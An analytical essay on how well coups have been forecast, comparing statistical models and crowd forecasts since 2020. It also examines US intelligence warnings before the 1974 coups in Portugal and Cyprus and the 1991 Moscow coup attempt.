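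CoupCast's available estimates end in August 2021, so they cover only the first 5 of the 20 attempts. Guinea's army took power on 5 September, and Sudan had two attempts that autumn. One Earth Future gave the project to the University of Central Florida in December. Its executive director told The Washington Post that he had come to doubt whether the predictions could meaningfully affect policy. Powell, who now directs CoupCast at the University of Kentucky, planned to relaunch it in spring 2025, but the project's page still offers no newer estimates.

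CoupCast also produced totals for whole regions, and its users badly misjudged what was coming. After Mali's coup in 2020, the Financial Times asked whether coups were making a comeback in Africa. A reply republished by the International Republican Institute (IRI) called a comeback "highly improbable". It cited CoupCast's estimates of collective risk, which had fallen from 71% in 2019 to 57% in 2020 for Africa, and from 93% to 83% for the world.

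Six attempts followed in Africa in 2021 alone. If the 57% was the chance of at least one attempt in a year, and attempts occur independently, the expected number λ follows from the chance of having none:

e^(−λ) = 1 − 0.57 = 0.43, so λ ≈ 0.84

If the average is 0.84 a year, the chance of six or more in one year is about 1 in 4,000. This is not a fair test of CoupCast's 2021 forecasts, because it may have given a higher figure for 2021 than for 2020. But a jump this large suggests that the risks had changed or that each coup made the next one more likely. A model trained on data from the 2010s would have difficulty predicting either. The letter also relied on a general argument that today's economies are too interconnected for coups to return.

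### Tests run after the coups

Cebotari and colleagues published the most impressive results for this period, but they ran their model after the coups. The model covered 192 countries and used 55 variables, including growth, inflation, inequality, conflict and the age of the population. They trained it on data from 1970 to 2019, then used the previous year's data to predict each year from 2020 to 2022. Its AUC-ROC for those three years was 0.878, which is higher than Beger and Ward's 0.810 but well inside the margin of error around their score.

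Ten countries had at least one coup attempt between 2020 and early September 2023, and nine of them, all but Myanmar, were among the 25 that the model rated riskiest. Picking 25 of the 192 countries at random would have caught only one or two of the ten. The other 16 countries on the model's list had no coup attempt in that period, so its precision was 36%. The model gave none of the 25 an average probability above about 20% a year.

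The count of nine may overstate the model's foresight. Cebotari and colleagues ranked countries by their average predicted risk over all three years, and recent coups are among the model's main predictors. The forecast for 2022 therefore took account of Guinea's coup of September 2021, which would have raised Guinea's average and helped it to count as a success. The same is true of Mali, Chad and Sudan. To measure the model's foresight, one would need each country's rank in the year before its first coup.

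Gabon is the clearest success, because all three forecasts came before its August 2023 coup. But the coup fell outside the years the forecasts covered, so scoring each year separately would count all three as false alarms.

The paper also doesn't name the 16 countries that the model rated risky but that had no coup, citing "understandable sensitivities". Presumably the IMF would not want to tell a member government that its army might overthrow it. Outsiders can therefore check the model's hits but not its false alarms, which is also the usual problem in judging intelligence services. The omission makes later events harder to score too. Of the five attempts since September 2023, two were in Guinea-Bissau and Niger, which the model had already flagged. The other three were in Bolivia, Madagascar and Benin, which may or may not be among the unnamed 16.

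Cebotari and colleagues say that the model relied more on lasting differences between countries than on passing shocks. In Niger, the forecast was high mainly because of conflict and instability, along with coups in neighboring countries. In Gabon, the main reasons were inequality, weak democracy and poor governance. Both countries also had slow growth, young populations and recent coup attempts. The researchers did not try to predict the immediate triggers of coups, such as the dismissal of the head of Niger's presidential guard, which reportedly set off the July 2023 coup. They consider such triggers close to random.

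(They also believe they were the first to apply machine learning to predicting coups. They were not, since both CoupCast and Beger and Ward had used random forests years earlier.)

Master's students at the London School of Economics built a similar model with data on 150 countries from 1980 to 2024, described in LSE's *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?* They concluded that they could identify where the risk of a coup is high but not predict its exact timing. One of their methods compares a country with past cases that had similar political and economic conditions. For Burkina Faso in 2022, nine of the ten closest matches had gone on to have coups. The students describe this as risk identified in advance, but they did the work at least two years after Burkina Faso's coups.

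The model completely missed the storming of the US Capitol in January 2021 and of Brazil's government buildings in January 2023. The students took their events from the Cline Center, whose definition of a coup is much broader than Powell and Thyne's. They argue that a model of structural conditions can't detect crises that grow out of political rhetoric and the erosion of electoral norms. That seems right, and it is a serious limitation for forecasting power grabs in rich democracies. Wealth and strong institutions lower the risk these models estimate, so a rich democracy will get a low estimate until its institutions have visibly decayed.

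The students also propose a way to predict timing more closely. Because some countries always look risky, the students measure how many standard deviations a country's current risk is above its own historical average. Haiti's predicted probability in 2024 was about 0.3, which they call relatively low, but it was 1.57 standard deviations above Haiti's average, and they report that a coup followed within weeks.

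I would not put much weight on this example.

If a country's yearly scores follow a normal distribution, about 6% of them will be that far above average by chance, which would produce roughly nine such alarms a year across 150 countries. A probability of 0.3 is also not low for a coup, since it is higher than the average risk of any country in the IMF's ranking. It is also doubtful that the event was a coup. The students presumably mean the fall of Prime Minister Ariel Henry, whom armed gangs forced out in early 2024, and Powell and Thyne's definition excludes gangs because they are not part of the state.

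*Anatomy of a coup* (2022), by the risk consultancy Maplecroft, similarly reports that virtually every country with a successful coup in the previous five years had been in the top 40 of Maplecroft's instability index. Forty countries are about a fifth of the world's countries, and the index covers civil war and genocide as well as coups.

### How few predictors are robust

These models use dozens of variables, but researchers agree on very few of them. *When to Expect a Coup D'État?* (Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt, 2016) found that scholars had proposed about a hundred causes of coups without settling on a standard model. A researcher could therefore choose control variables that made a favorite theory look right.

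They tested 66 of the proposed causes on monthly data for 164 countries from 1952 to 2011, using a method called extreme bounds analysis. The basic equation is

Coup = β_M M + β_F F + β_Z Z + error

where F is the factor under test, M is a set of widely accepted factors that appear in every version, and Z is a set of up to three others from the list. The researchers estimate the equation, swap in a different Z, and estimate it again until they have tried the possible combinations. Choosing 3 controls from 65 gives 43,680 combinations for a single factor, which is how they came to run more than three million regressions. In the strictest version of the method, a factor is robust only if its effect keeps the same sign and remains statistically significant every time.

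Most of the 66 factors failed the test, but slow economic growth, previous coups, and other forms of political violence stood out. Gassebner and colleagues caution that a factor may matter even if it fails, because the test is very demanding. They consider the result encouraging, since it means a model of coups can be much simpler than the literature suggests. The task force had reached a similar conclusion with its four variables.

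Other studies disagree even about this short list. The LSE students found that economic growth was a weak predictor and that the military's influence in government was by far the strongest. Cebotari and colleagues, however, found growth to be among the main reasons for the high forecasts in Niger and Gabon. Studies also disagree about whether coups spread across borders. Gassebner and colleagues cite earlier work by Miller and others that found no contagion, but in the IMF's model, coups in neighboring countries were an important part of Niger's risk.

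Brewer (2026), in *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes*, a Council on Foreign Relations guide for US policymakers, writes that most scholars consider a history of coups the structural factor most likely to raise the chance of another. This helps to explain why models with such different variables produce such similar lists. It also explains why they have trouble predicting a country's first coup in many years.

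Gassebner and colleagues' account of why coups happen suggests a reason why better data of this kind may not help much with timing. They assume that plotters compare the status quo with the expected value of an attempt:

E(U) = p × B + (1 − p) × C

Here p is the chance of success, B is what the plotters gain if they succeed, and C is what they suffer if they fail. Most of the proposed predictors matter because they affect p, which depends heavily on whether officers can recruit and reassure each other in secret. Poverty and past coups are only rough indicators of whether they can. The officers' conversations would be direct evidence, but a forecaster working from public data cannot hear them.

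Brewer therefore advises policymakers to prepare contingency plans for the countries where a crisis would matter most to the United States, and not to expect advance warning of a coup.

### Crowd forecasts and Madagascar

People who follow the news could in principle do better than these models, because they can react to a mutiny or a rumor the same day. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will there be a successful coup d'état in Africa* (2024) asked an online crowd, on a rolling basis, whether a coup, including a self-coup, would succeed anywhere in Africa within the next six months. Between August 2024 and October 2025, 95 people made 838 forecasts.

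The question closed when soldiers took power in Madagascar. After weeks of protests, an elite army unit called CAPSAT mutinied, President Andry Rajoelina fled, and the unit's commander, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, became the country's leader. RAND's note on the result dates the start of the coup to Sunday, 12 September 2025, but it was 12 October. (12 September was a Friday.)

The crowd's final forecast before the coup was 28%. One forecast can't show whether a crowd is well calibrated, which means that events it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. RAND did publish the crowd's figure at the end of eight scoring periods, and we can compare each with the six months that followed. The last column is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 0 is perfect and lower is better:

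| End of period | Forecast | Successful coup within six months? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2024 | 53% | No | 0.28 |
| 1 November 2024 | 51% | No | 0.26 |
| 1 December 2024 | 54% | No | 0.29 |
| 1 January 2025 | 49% | No | 0.24 |
| 1 February 2025 | 43% | No | 0.18 |
| 1 March 2025 | 45% | No | 0.20 |
| 1 April 2025 | 41% | No | 0.17 |
| 12 October 2025 | 28% | Yes | 0.52 |

The average is 0.27, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The crowd's forecasts were highest when no coup was coming and lowest on the day one began.

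Part of the difficulty was choosing a base rate. One participant, in a comment on the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024) site, used Powell and Thyne's data from 1960 to 2023 and found 1.65 successful African coups a year, which implies about a 56% chance of at least one in any six months. Another participant looked only at the years since 2000 and guessed that 30 to 35% of six-month periods had contained one. Answering 33% throughout would have scored 0.15, much better than the crowd, while answering 56% would have scored 0.30. The crowd's forecast began near 56% and drifted below 33%.

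These forecasts don't establish that the crowd is bad at this. The eight periods overlap so much that they amount to little more than two independent tests, and the result depends on small differences in timing. The six months after 1 April ended eleven days before Madagascar's coup, so the forecast of 41% narrowly missed being on the right side. The series does show that the crowd didn't foresee this coup in any useful sense. A 28% chance spread evenly over Africa's 54 countries is about 0.6% for each, and forecasters had no way to single out Madagascar in their answers, even if they all had it in mind.

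Metaculus, another forecasting site, asked a similar question in *Will there be a successful coup in Africa or Latin America* (2025). Twenty-two forecasters gave a 25% chance of a coup between early February and the end of April 2025, and none happened. This nearly matches RAND's estimate, since a 43% chance over six months is equivalent to about 25% over three.

AI systems have also begun to forecast coups. In November 2025, Metaculus opened a question about whether a coup would succeed in Africa or Latin America before the end of the year, and included bots in the community forecast. With six weeks left to run, the 97 forecasters put the chance at 30%. At a constant rate, that is equivalent to roughly 77% over six months, far above anything in RAND's series.

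Metaculus annulled the question on 19 November, so the forecast was never scored. A week later, army officers in Guinea-Bissau overthrew President Umaro Sissoco Embaló. Metaculus had also combined the human and bot forecasts into one number, so a score would not have shown how accurate the AI systems were. No published test from 2025 or 2026 seems to have scored AI systems separately on coups.

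## Portugal and Cyprus, 1974: two coups examined by Congress

Unlike statistical forecasters, foreign intelligence services can sometimes hear what officers tell each other in private, but outsiders can rarely check how the services interpret it. In 1975 a committee of the US House of Representatives obtained enough records from American intelligence agencies to reconstruct how they had missed the 1974 coups in Portugal and Cyprus.

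### The Pike Committee

The House set up its Select Committee on Intelligence in early 1975, after *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had been spying on Americans at home. It is known as the Pike Committee after Otis Pike, the New York Democrat who became chairman that July. *The Pike Committee Investigations and the CIA* (Haines, 1998) explains that a parallel Senate inquiry concentrated on illegal activities, while Pike wanted to know what the agencies cost and how well they worked. His staff could subpoena documents, question analysts and read the agencies' own reviews of their mistakes, which gave them access that few outsiders have ever had to the record of warnings before a coup.

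In January 1976 the House voted 246 to 124 to withhold the report of its Select Committee on Intelligence until the president certified that releasing it would not harm intelligence work. The journalist Daniel Schorr gave a copy to *The Village Voice*, which published most of it in February. A university teacher later retyped Schorr's copy and published it in full as *The Unexpurgated Pike Report* (1992).

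Pike's staff had about five months to work, and they never saw the CIA's raw reports from Lisbon for the half year before the Portuguese coup. The State Department withheld all but one of the 136 cables on Cyprus that it sent or received through a restricted channel in July 1974.

The committee's cases were not representative, although it described them as "a representative spectrum of recent events". Apart from the two coups, its foreign cases were the Tet offensive in Vietnam, the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia, the 1973 Arab-Israeli war and India's first nuclear test. All of them had caught American agencies at least partly by surprise. The committee had also requested records, according to Haines, on the 1972 declarations of martial law in the Philippines and South Korea, which were the closest things on its list to self-coups, but its report has no chapter on either.

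The agencies' internal reviews had the same bias. Shryock (1977), in *The Intelligence Community Post-Mortem Program, 1973-1975*, recalls that his office produced seven "post-mortems" in two years and only one paper about a success. He had helped run the program and was writing from memory, without access to the documents. People seldom demand an inquiry into warnings that prove right, like the CIA's before the Moscow coup of August 1991.

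American agencies missed both coups, but the committee's findings can't give us a success rate because the investigators picked these cases for being surprises. The cases can still show how a well-funded service fails to see a coup coming.

The CIA's special counsel called the draft report an "unrelenting indictment" and complained that it dealt almost entirely with failures. It did, but that doesn't make its individual findings wrong. On Cyprus, the agencies' own post-mortem had already reached much the same conclusion.

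### Portugal, April 1974

By 1974 Portugal had been a dictatorship for more than four decades, and its army had spent thirteen years fighting independence movements in Africa. On 25 April a group of mostly junior officers, the Armed Forces Movement, overthrew the prime minister, Marcelo Caetano. The operation took 19 hours, according to Revista IDEES, a Catalan journal.

The officers had been open about their discontent. In October 1973 the US defense attaché in Lisbon, whose job was to follow the Portuguese armed forces, reported rumors of a coup plot. Two weeks later he reported that 860 captains had signed a petition about their conditions. By December more than 1,500 junior officers had signed a petition complaining to the government.

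In February 1974 General António de Spínola, the deputy chief of staff of the armed forces, published a book criticizing the African wars. The embassy's cable of 5 March, summarized in the State Department's *Portugal, 1973–1976*, described a political crisis over the book. Spínola and his superior, General Francisco Costa Gomes, then refused to take part in a show of military support for Caetano, and both lost their posts. On 16 March an infantry regiment mutinied and tried to march on Lisbon. The government put down the mutiny the same day, then arrested leftists and purged the officer corps.

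American newspapers covered all the events of February and March. William Hyland, the director of the State Department's intelligence bureau, told the committee that those events should have prompted speculation about a major crisis. His bureau had last analyzed Portugal in late March, when it expected a continuing power struggle but no military revolt.

The attaché had read the captains' petition in a similar way, writing that they had "no intentions of revolution" and wanted only to improve the army and the country. The committee found no sign that he had tried to meet the captains or recorded their names, and nobody in Washington had asked him to. When he heard at a party that Spanish and Portuguese officers were discussing what to do if "extremists" overthrew Caetano, he did not report who the officers or the extremists were.

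The Americans were also talking to the wrong people. The attaché's office had six officers, and its only institutional sources were senior figures in the Portuguese military, according to Revista IDEES. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, wrote twice to urge the officers to travel more and spend less time at diplomatic parties. Only the most junior officer, a Navy lieutenant, made any real effort to learn more.

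The attaché's reports show that the DIA knew about the officers' protests, though it learned almost nothing about the officers taking part. Revista IDEES overstates this gap when it concludes that the DIA received no information about the protests.

The CIA station was smaller still, with three officers, including a newly arrived chief. CIA officials told the committee that it depended heavily for information on the Portuguese security service, the DGS, which was Caetano's political police. After the failed march on Lisbon, the CIA forecast no further attempt for some months, but one came within six weeks. According to Revista IDEES, the DGS's optimism probably influenced the forecast.

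The US ambassador, Stuart Nash Scott, came closer to foreseeing the coup. In March he wrote that a "better planned and less impetuous" uprising could follow the failed one. But he believed that the government had removed the movement's leaders in Portugal for the time being, and he thought the officers' aims were mainly professional. He was visiting an air base in the Azores when the coup began.

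The only attempt at a deeper analysis was a CIA study originally titled "Cracks in the Façade". The official responsible for it covered about 25 European countries with one assistant. He had worked on the study for nearly a month and had almost finished it when the coup came. Finishing earlier might not have helped much. The study would have been a structural warning at best, and the committee judged that the draft had missed the real causes of the officers' discontent.

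On the night of the coup, someone telephoned the home of Richard Post, the diplomat in charge of the embassy in Scott's absence. A guard took the call and shouted "Danger, danger" over the intercom. According to Revista IDEES, Post's wife, half asleep, told him this was the guard's name, and the couple went back to bed until a military attaché called at six to say there were tanks in the streets.

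Even after the coup, the Americans didn't know who was behind it. On 26 April the CIA credited Spínola with having "masterfully organised and led" it. In the following days, State Department officials told *The New York Times* that Washington knew the people behind the coup well. By 8 May the CIA had concluded that the younger officers had seized power first and then asked Spínola to lead the new junta.

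### What Caetano's police knew

Hyland's testimony in October 1975 infuriated Henry Kissinger, who had been secretary of state at the time of the coup. According to Revista IDEES, he exclaimed, "How the hell were we supposed to know more than Caetano knew?" The question was reasonable, since Caetano had a political police force working in its own country and the CIA had three people in Lisbon.

The available evidence partly supports him. The DGS had arrested some of the officers involved in the March rising, so it knew of the movement and some of its members. But it did not stop the coup a few weeks later, and Revista IDEES reports that the Western services with links to the DGS were also unaware that the coup was coming. The DGS and the CIA had agreed that there was no cause for alarm about a communist overthrow. They may well have been right about the communists, but the threat to the regime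 came from the army.

This evidence is thin because it mostly concerns what the DGS told foreigners, and a police force might reassure an ally while worrying in private. Without the DGS's own files, we can't rule out that some of its officers expected the coup but failed to convince their superiors.

Kissinger's defense also has two weaknesses. First, Caetano did know that he was in trouble, because his government had received the petition, dismissed the two generals and put down a mutiny, though he apparently lacked a tactical warning. Second, Washington's analysts had failed to give even a clear structural warning, although most of the evidence for one was in American newspapers.

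The CIA also relied on Caetano's police, the DGS, and so shared his ignorance. A foreign service can know more than the threatened ruler only if it has sources he lacks, and the captains were obvious people to approach because they had every reason to hide from the DGS. They might not have confided in an American, since the United States was Caetano's ally, but hardly anyone tried to find out.

### Cyprus, July 1974

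The CIA had much better access to Dimitrios Ioannides, the Greek general behind the Cyprus coup, who had taken power in Athens in November 1973. Cyprus was an independent state with a Greek majority and a Turkish minority of about 18%. Many Greek nationalists wanted to unite it with Greece, and Turkey had threatened to use force to prevent this. Ioannides also wanted union, and he detested the island's president, Archbishop Makarios, whom he regarded as soft on communism.

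On 15 July 1974 Ioannides used the Cypriot National Guard, which had Greek officers, to overthrow Makarios. Turkey invaded five days later. The overthrow is a borderline coup under Powell and Thyne's definition, which allows foreigners to help but not to lead. Because Ioannides directed it from Athens, he was the person the CIA needed to watch, and its station there was in direct contact with him.

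Ioannides was open with the CIA about his thinking. In early June, the agency reported his claim that Greece could remove Makarios within 24 hours with little bloodshed. On 7 June the *National Intelligence Daily*, a digest for senior officials, warned that he was considering this if Makarios made an "extremely provocative move". Later that month he told his CIA contact that if the provocations continued, he would have to either write off Cyprus or eliminate Makarios as a factor. On 29 June analysts wrote that he was unlikely to act soon unless Makarios pressed "the National Guard issue too far".

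Within days Makarios sent the Greek government an open letter demanding that it withdraw its officers from the National Guard and accusing men in Athens of trying to kill him. ThePrint quotes a Greek intelligence report of 4 July on the "fear and disquiet" that talk of expelling the officers had caused among nationalists. Three senior Greek diplomats who favored a softer line on Cyprus resigned.

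The analysts had named the trigger in advance, and it had now occurred. But on 3 July the CIA also received a report from an "untested source" that Ioannides had decided not to remove Makarios for now. Analysts highlighted this report and stopped warning of a coup. On the morning of 15 July, the *National Intelligence Bulletin* reported that Ioannides was "taking a moderate line while he plays for time".

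Bayes' rule shows why the tip deserved little weight:

odds of a coup after the tip = odds before × P(tip if he plans a coup) / P(tip if he has dropped the plan)

Ioannides might have let the Americans know he had dropped his plan because it was true, but he had at least as much reason to plant that message if he was about to act, so the fraction is close to 1 and the odds should barely change. The tip would have been stronger evidence if it had come from someone with a record of accurate reports and no reason to help him. According to the same report, Ioannides had also just spent several days discussing a contingency plan with the armed forces in case of a showdown with Makarios, which was a reason for concern.

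According to Shryock's summary, the post-mortem of January 1975 offered several explanations for the mistake. A dispute between Greece and Turkey over the Aegean seabed had distracted the analysts. They may also have wanted to believe the tip. And they may have thought it irrational for Ioannides to risk a war with Turkey and the anger of the United States for the sake of Cyprus. That judgment would have been right, since Turkey invaded and Ioannides fell from power, but he took the risk anyway. Analysts had made a similar mistake in autumn 1973, when they reasoned that Arab leaders would not start a war they were bound to lose.

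Past false alarms also made it harder to warn again. State Department witnesses joked to the committee about how often their Cyprus specialists had predicted coups. One former intelligence official said it becomes embarrassing after a while to keep reporting an impending crisis.

Some officials objected that the post-mortem relied on hindsight and that nobody can be expected to predict the date of a coup. Shryock replied that it had blamed the analysts not for missing the date but for implying in July that a coup was unlikely in the near future, after they had correctly warned in June that Ioannides might soon act. This seems fair, since an analyst who doesn't know whether a coup is coming can leave an existing warning in place.

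### The message to Ioannides

The committee titled its chapter on Cyprus "failure of intelligence and policy" because some American officials had taken the danger seriously. On 29 June Kissinger approved a cable instructing Henry Tasca, the ambassador in Athens, to tell Ioannides in person that the United States opposed any move against Makarios. Tasca instead passed a more general message through the regular government, because Ioannides held no official post and preferred to deal with the CIA. Tasca told the committee that Joseph Sisco, a senior State Department official, had agreed to this, but others disputed his account.

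Thomas Boyatt, who ran the State Department's Cyprus desk, thought this was a disastrous mistake. His dissenting memorandum of August 1974 appears with the department's reply in its *Critique of the Substantive Handling of the Cyprus Crisis* (1974). Boyatt wrote that the department first suggested on 17 May that Ioannides be warned, and that Tasca repeatedly argued against it. He doubted that anyone in Washington knew whether Ioannides ever received the message. He believed a strong warning would have prevented the coup, though he conceded that he could not prove it.

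The department's planning staff replied that the intelligence from Athens had been contradictory and that Ioannides might have ignored a stronger warning. Even if he had listened, the United States might have offended a government that hosted important American facilities. The staff also admitted that he might have backed down and then lost power to civilians, which would have been far better than the war that followed.

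The committee largely sided with Boyatt, but its findings are not independent confirmation of his account, since its footnotes quote his memorandum at length. They include his complaint that Ioannides had "bemused and bedazzled" the CIA station and the ambassador. Kissinger did not let Boyatt testify. In a resolution held by the Ford Library, the committee agreed to accept his memorandum mixed in with other papers, provided that someone certified that the whole text was there.

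Ioannides's circle later claimed that Washington had known of the coup in advance and raised no objection. The committee could not settle this without the cables it had been refused. Decades later, Constandinos's *US-British Policy on Cyprus, 1964-1974* used declassified British and American files and still found that the role of US intelligence in the coup "remains nebulous". If some officials wanted Makarios gone, their silence would tell us little about how hard the coup was to foresee.

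Boyatt's argument also implies that the accuracy of warnings is hard to judge. If Tasca had confronted Ioannides in June and Ioannides had given up the plan, there would have been no coup, and that month's warnings would have looked like yet another false alarm from the Cyprus desk.

### Missing evidence and misread evidence

In Portugal, the main failure was in collecting intelligence. Washington had evidence that officers were unhappy, but its people in Lisbon had hardly any sources among the plotters. Better analysts could have warned about the regime, but they could not have worked out what the captains were planning from reports that didn't name them.

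In Cyprus, the CIA's main failure was misinterpreting the information it had. It knew who might carry out a coup and what would provoke him, but it misjudged the timing after the provocation came. The committee also found gaps in collection. The ambassador had told CIA officers not to cultivate sources among Turkish Cypriots, and they had orders to avoid direct contact with a Greek paramilitary group that opposed Makarios. But the committee concluded that more evidence probably could not have overcome the analysts' mistakes.

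Chile's coup of September 1973 looks more like Cyprus than Portugal. In an informal review, one of Shryock's colleagues found that analysts had covered the country's growing turmoil respectably. He also found that they had enough good information to warn that a coup was likely soon, but had not really done so. No senior official followed up on his findings.

Ioannides may really have dropped the idea of a coup and then changed his mind, although the committee treated the tip of 3 July as a probable ruse and Boyatt was sure that Ioannides had deliberately misled the Americans. When a plan depends on one man's decision, even someone who talks to him regularly may be unable to detect it before he decides.

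Very few other people may have known about the Cyprus coup in advance. Greece has released 58 intelligence service bulletins from that summer, and Proto Thema (2024) infers from them that the service did not help organize the coup. This is weak evidence because, as the newspaper acknowledges, nobody would expect to find a plot in a routine bulletin. But the Portuguese movement grew out of protests by hundreds of officers, any of whom might have talked to an attaché who asked.

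## Moscow, August 1991: a warning that was given

American intelligence did much better in 1991, when hardliners tried to overthrow the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev. Months in advance, the CIA had described their motive, named several of the plotters and identified what would provoke them. On 17 August, the day before the plotters acted, President George H. W. Bush went over a CIA warning. Yet his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, later said he had received no warning that month that a coup was about to occur. Gorbachev had laughed at an earlier warning.

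By 1991 the Soviet economy was collapsing and several republics wanted independence. Gorbachev had agreed to a union treaty, due to be signed on 20 August, that would give much of Moscow's power to the republics. On the 18th the plotters confined him to his holiday home in Crimea. The next day, The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour reported that a committee of eight, led by Vice President Gennady Yanayev, had declared a state of emergency and announced that Gorbachev was ill. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, called a general strike. The general whose troops had orders to attack Yeltsin refused, and the coup had failed by 21 August.

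### What the CIA wrote

Fischer, in *At Cold War's End*, a volume that the CIA published in 1999, reprinted the main assessments. Of the three he chose from the year before the coup, only the first puts a number on the danger. In November 1990, analysts from across the US intelligence agencies gave military intervention in politics a chance of "1 in 5 or less" over the next year. They had three possibilities in mind: a coup, a local commander acting on his own, and martial law on Gorbachev's orders. They considered a coup the least likely. If the three don't overlap, the least likely can make up no more than a third of the total, so the analysts were giving a coup at most about 7%:

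0.20 / 3 = 0.067

That is high for a coup, since the average country's risk is about 1% a year, but a hurried reader would probably have remembered the words "least likely".

The analysts reasoned that plotters would struggle to coordinate many units in secret, that the army was politically divided, and that the public might resist. They were largely right about the army and the public, which helps explain why the coup failed, but the plotters tried anyway. The CIA's analysts may have made a similar mistake about Cyprus.

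By April the analysts were much more worried, but they had stopped giving numerical estimates. On the 25th George Kolt, who ran the CIA's Office of Soviet Analysis, sent the National Security Council a memorandum called "The Soviet Cauldron". Fischer, in his preface for the CIA, calls it the most prescient assessment of the period. Kolt wrote that leaders of the army, the interior ministry and the KGB were preparing to use force in politics. He cited a report that the defense minister, Dmitry Yazov, had ordered his forces in Germany to form especially reliable units. He also noted that some 50,000 troops had deployed smoothly into Moscow on 28 March, which suggested that a command structure for such an operation already existed. He described a hardline seizure of power as one of several "explosive events" that had become "increasingly possible".

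A second paper, *The Gorbachev Succession*, followed four days later. It answered a request of the same title from Gompert and Hewett (1991), who had asked the CIA on behalf of the National Security Council how Gorbachev might fall and how probable each scenario was. The paper's released text contains no numerical probabilities, but it identifies the most likely catalyst for a coup as hardliners' fear that Gorbachev was about to share real power with the republics. The analysts thought they could probably detect preparations for a nationwide state of emergency, but not the moves before a coup. Even if they noticed those moves, they wrote, "their intent would not be clear".

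*The CIA Vindicated*, by Berkowitz and Richelson, reports that in May the agency forecast a major shift of power to the republics within a year unless a "traditionalist coup" blocked it. The last joint estimate before the coup, in June, looked five years ahead and was deliberately "more speculative, and less predictive" than earlier ones. One of its four scenarios was a hardline takeover. The analysts thought an attempt would become more likely as the country approached either reform or breakup, but that a takeover was the least likely of the four outcomes to last.

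### What the analysts foresaw

The two April papers can be compared with what happened in August:

| | Expected in April | What happened in August |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A real power-sharing deal with the republics | The plotters moved two days before the treaty signing |
| Plotters | KGB chief Vladimir Kryuchkov as the critical figure, with Yazov, Yanayev and Interior Minister Boris Pugo as willing accomplices | All four were on the committee of eight |
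| Method | An ultimatum to Gorbachev, with Yanayev taking over as president, or a "committee of national salvation" | Yanayev took over at the head of an emergency committee |
| First target | Yeltsin and other democrats, whom the plotters would arrest or kill | Yeltsin remained free and led the resistance |
| Result | Short-term success "far from assured", and failure within a few years at most | Collapse in three days |
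| Date | None | 18–19 August |

*The Gorbachev Succession* lists ten leading hardliners, five of whom joined the eight-member committee, for a precision of 50% and a recall of 63%. One of the five was Prime Minister Valentin Pavlov, whom the analysts thought unlikely to be a key actor. The list is less impressive than it looks, because any coup in Moscow would have needed the KGB, the army or the police, and anyone guessing would have started with the men who ran them. Identifying the trigger showed more foresight. The analysts did so in April, and once Gorbachev had set a date for the signing, knowing the trigger narrowed the period of risk from months to a few days.

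They did not foresee how badly the plotters would carry out the coup. They expected it to begin with Yeltsin's arrest, strict censorship and an intimidating display of force, and they doubted that the plotters could hold the army together afterward. The plotters failed even at the first step. According to the National Security Archive (2011), a research group that publishes declassified documents, the resistance from Gorbachev, the Russian democrats and foreign governments surprised the plotters.

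### The mayor's note

The most specific warning came from Moscow's mayor, Gavriil Popov. Jack Matlock, the US ambassador, describes it in an interview, Carnegie Council's *Ambassador Jack Matlock on the 1991 Soviet Coup Attempt* (2011). On Thursday 20 June, Popov visited Matlock at home. Both men assumed the room was bugged, so they chatted about politics while Popov wrote on a slip of paper that a coup against Gorbachev was being prepared and could come at any time, even the next day. He wanted Matlock to tell Yeltsin, who was in Washington. Matlock wrote back to ask who was behind it, and Popov wrote down the names of Kryuchkov, Yazov, Pavlov, and Anatoly Lukyanov, the chairman of the Soviet parliament.

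Yeltsin saw the message at the White House that morning and said Gorbachev should be told. Matlock agreed to do it but insisted on leaving out the plotters' names, and he left out Popov's too. He could not confirm the plotters' names, and he thought it would look like an "outrageous provocation" for an American ambassador to accuse the heads of the KGB, the army, the government and the parliament. He told Gorbachev only that the United States had more than a rumor of a move against him but could not confirm it. Popov's tactical warning therefore reached Gorbachev without any details he could check.

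Gorbachev laughed and made a remark to his aide about naive Americans. Then he grew serious, asked Matlock to thank Bush, and said he had things well in hand. Matlock suspected Gorbachev was thinking of something else. That Monday, without Gorbachev's approval, Pavlov had asked parliament for some of the president's powers, and on Friday Gorbachev had the proposal voted down. Matlock later told RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster, that he thought Gorbachev had misunderstood the warning. Gorbachev gave a different reason that November. According to an editorial in the Los Angeles Times (1991), he had disregarded the American warnings, including one from Secretary of State James Baker to the Soviet foreign minister, because he thought only a "madman" would attempt a coup.

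The specific information we can trace came from Popov, who took it to the ambassador in person. The editorial, however, treats the episode as a tribute to American intelligence, and Bush's spokesman said the government had had "fairly specific information".

It is also unclear how good Popov's information was. He said the coup might come the next day, but it came two months later. He may have heard talk of Pavlov's maneuver in parliament, in which case Gorbachev dealt with the threat correctly. But three of the four men Popov named joined the August committee. In a letter held by the Gorbachev Foundation (2011), Matlock writes that he is convinced Kryuchkov led the conspiracy and that Lukyanov was probably part of it.

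The day after Matlock's visit, Bush telephoned Gorbachev on a KGB-maintained line and let slip that the source was Popov. When Gorbachev next saw Popov, he shook his finger and asked why he was telling the Americans fairy tales. Popov later suggested that the slip may have helped, because Kryuchkov would have realized he had a leak and stopped his preparations, which might explain why the coup was so poorly organized. Matlock finds this plausible, but it is a guess, and the treaty deadline gave the plotters another reason to act before they were ready.

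### How the White House read the warnings

The CIA addressed *The Gorbachev Succession* to only four people: Gompert, Hewett, Scowcroft and Scowcroft's deputy, Robert Gates. A colleague, Nicholas Burns, called the paper "out-dated" in a note to Hewett on 30 April because it predated Gorbachev's recent agreement with the leaders of nine republics. He wanted a section on how Gorbachev might survive, though he thought the pages on who might remove him, and how, were much more useful.

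Burns was wrong about the timing, since the paper discusses the agreement and describes it as unlikely to last. His more serious mistake was to treat the agreement as good news for Gorbachev, when the paper had named that kind of deal as the most likely trigger for a coup. The agreement led to the union treaty.

The last warning was in the President's Daily Brief, the CIA's morning report, on Saturday 17 August. Berkowitz (2008), in *U.S. Intelligence Estimates of the Soviet Collapse*, compares how Bush and Gates describe it in their memoirs. Gates, who handed Bush the document, writes that it warned of a "strong chance" that the hardliners would act within days. Bush remembers reading that they might feel compelled to act, and adds that there was no specific information on what might happen or when. He asked Gates whether the warning was serious, and Gates said it was.

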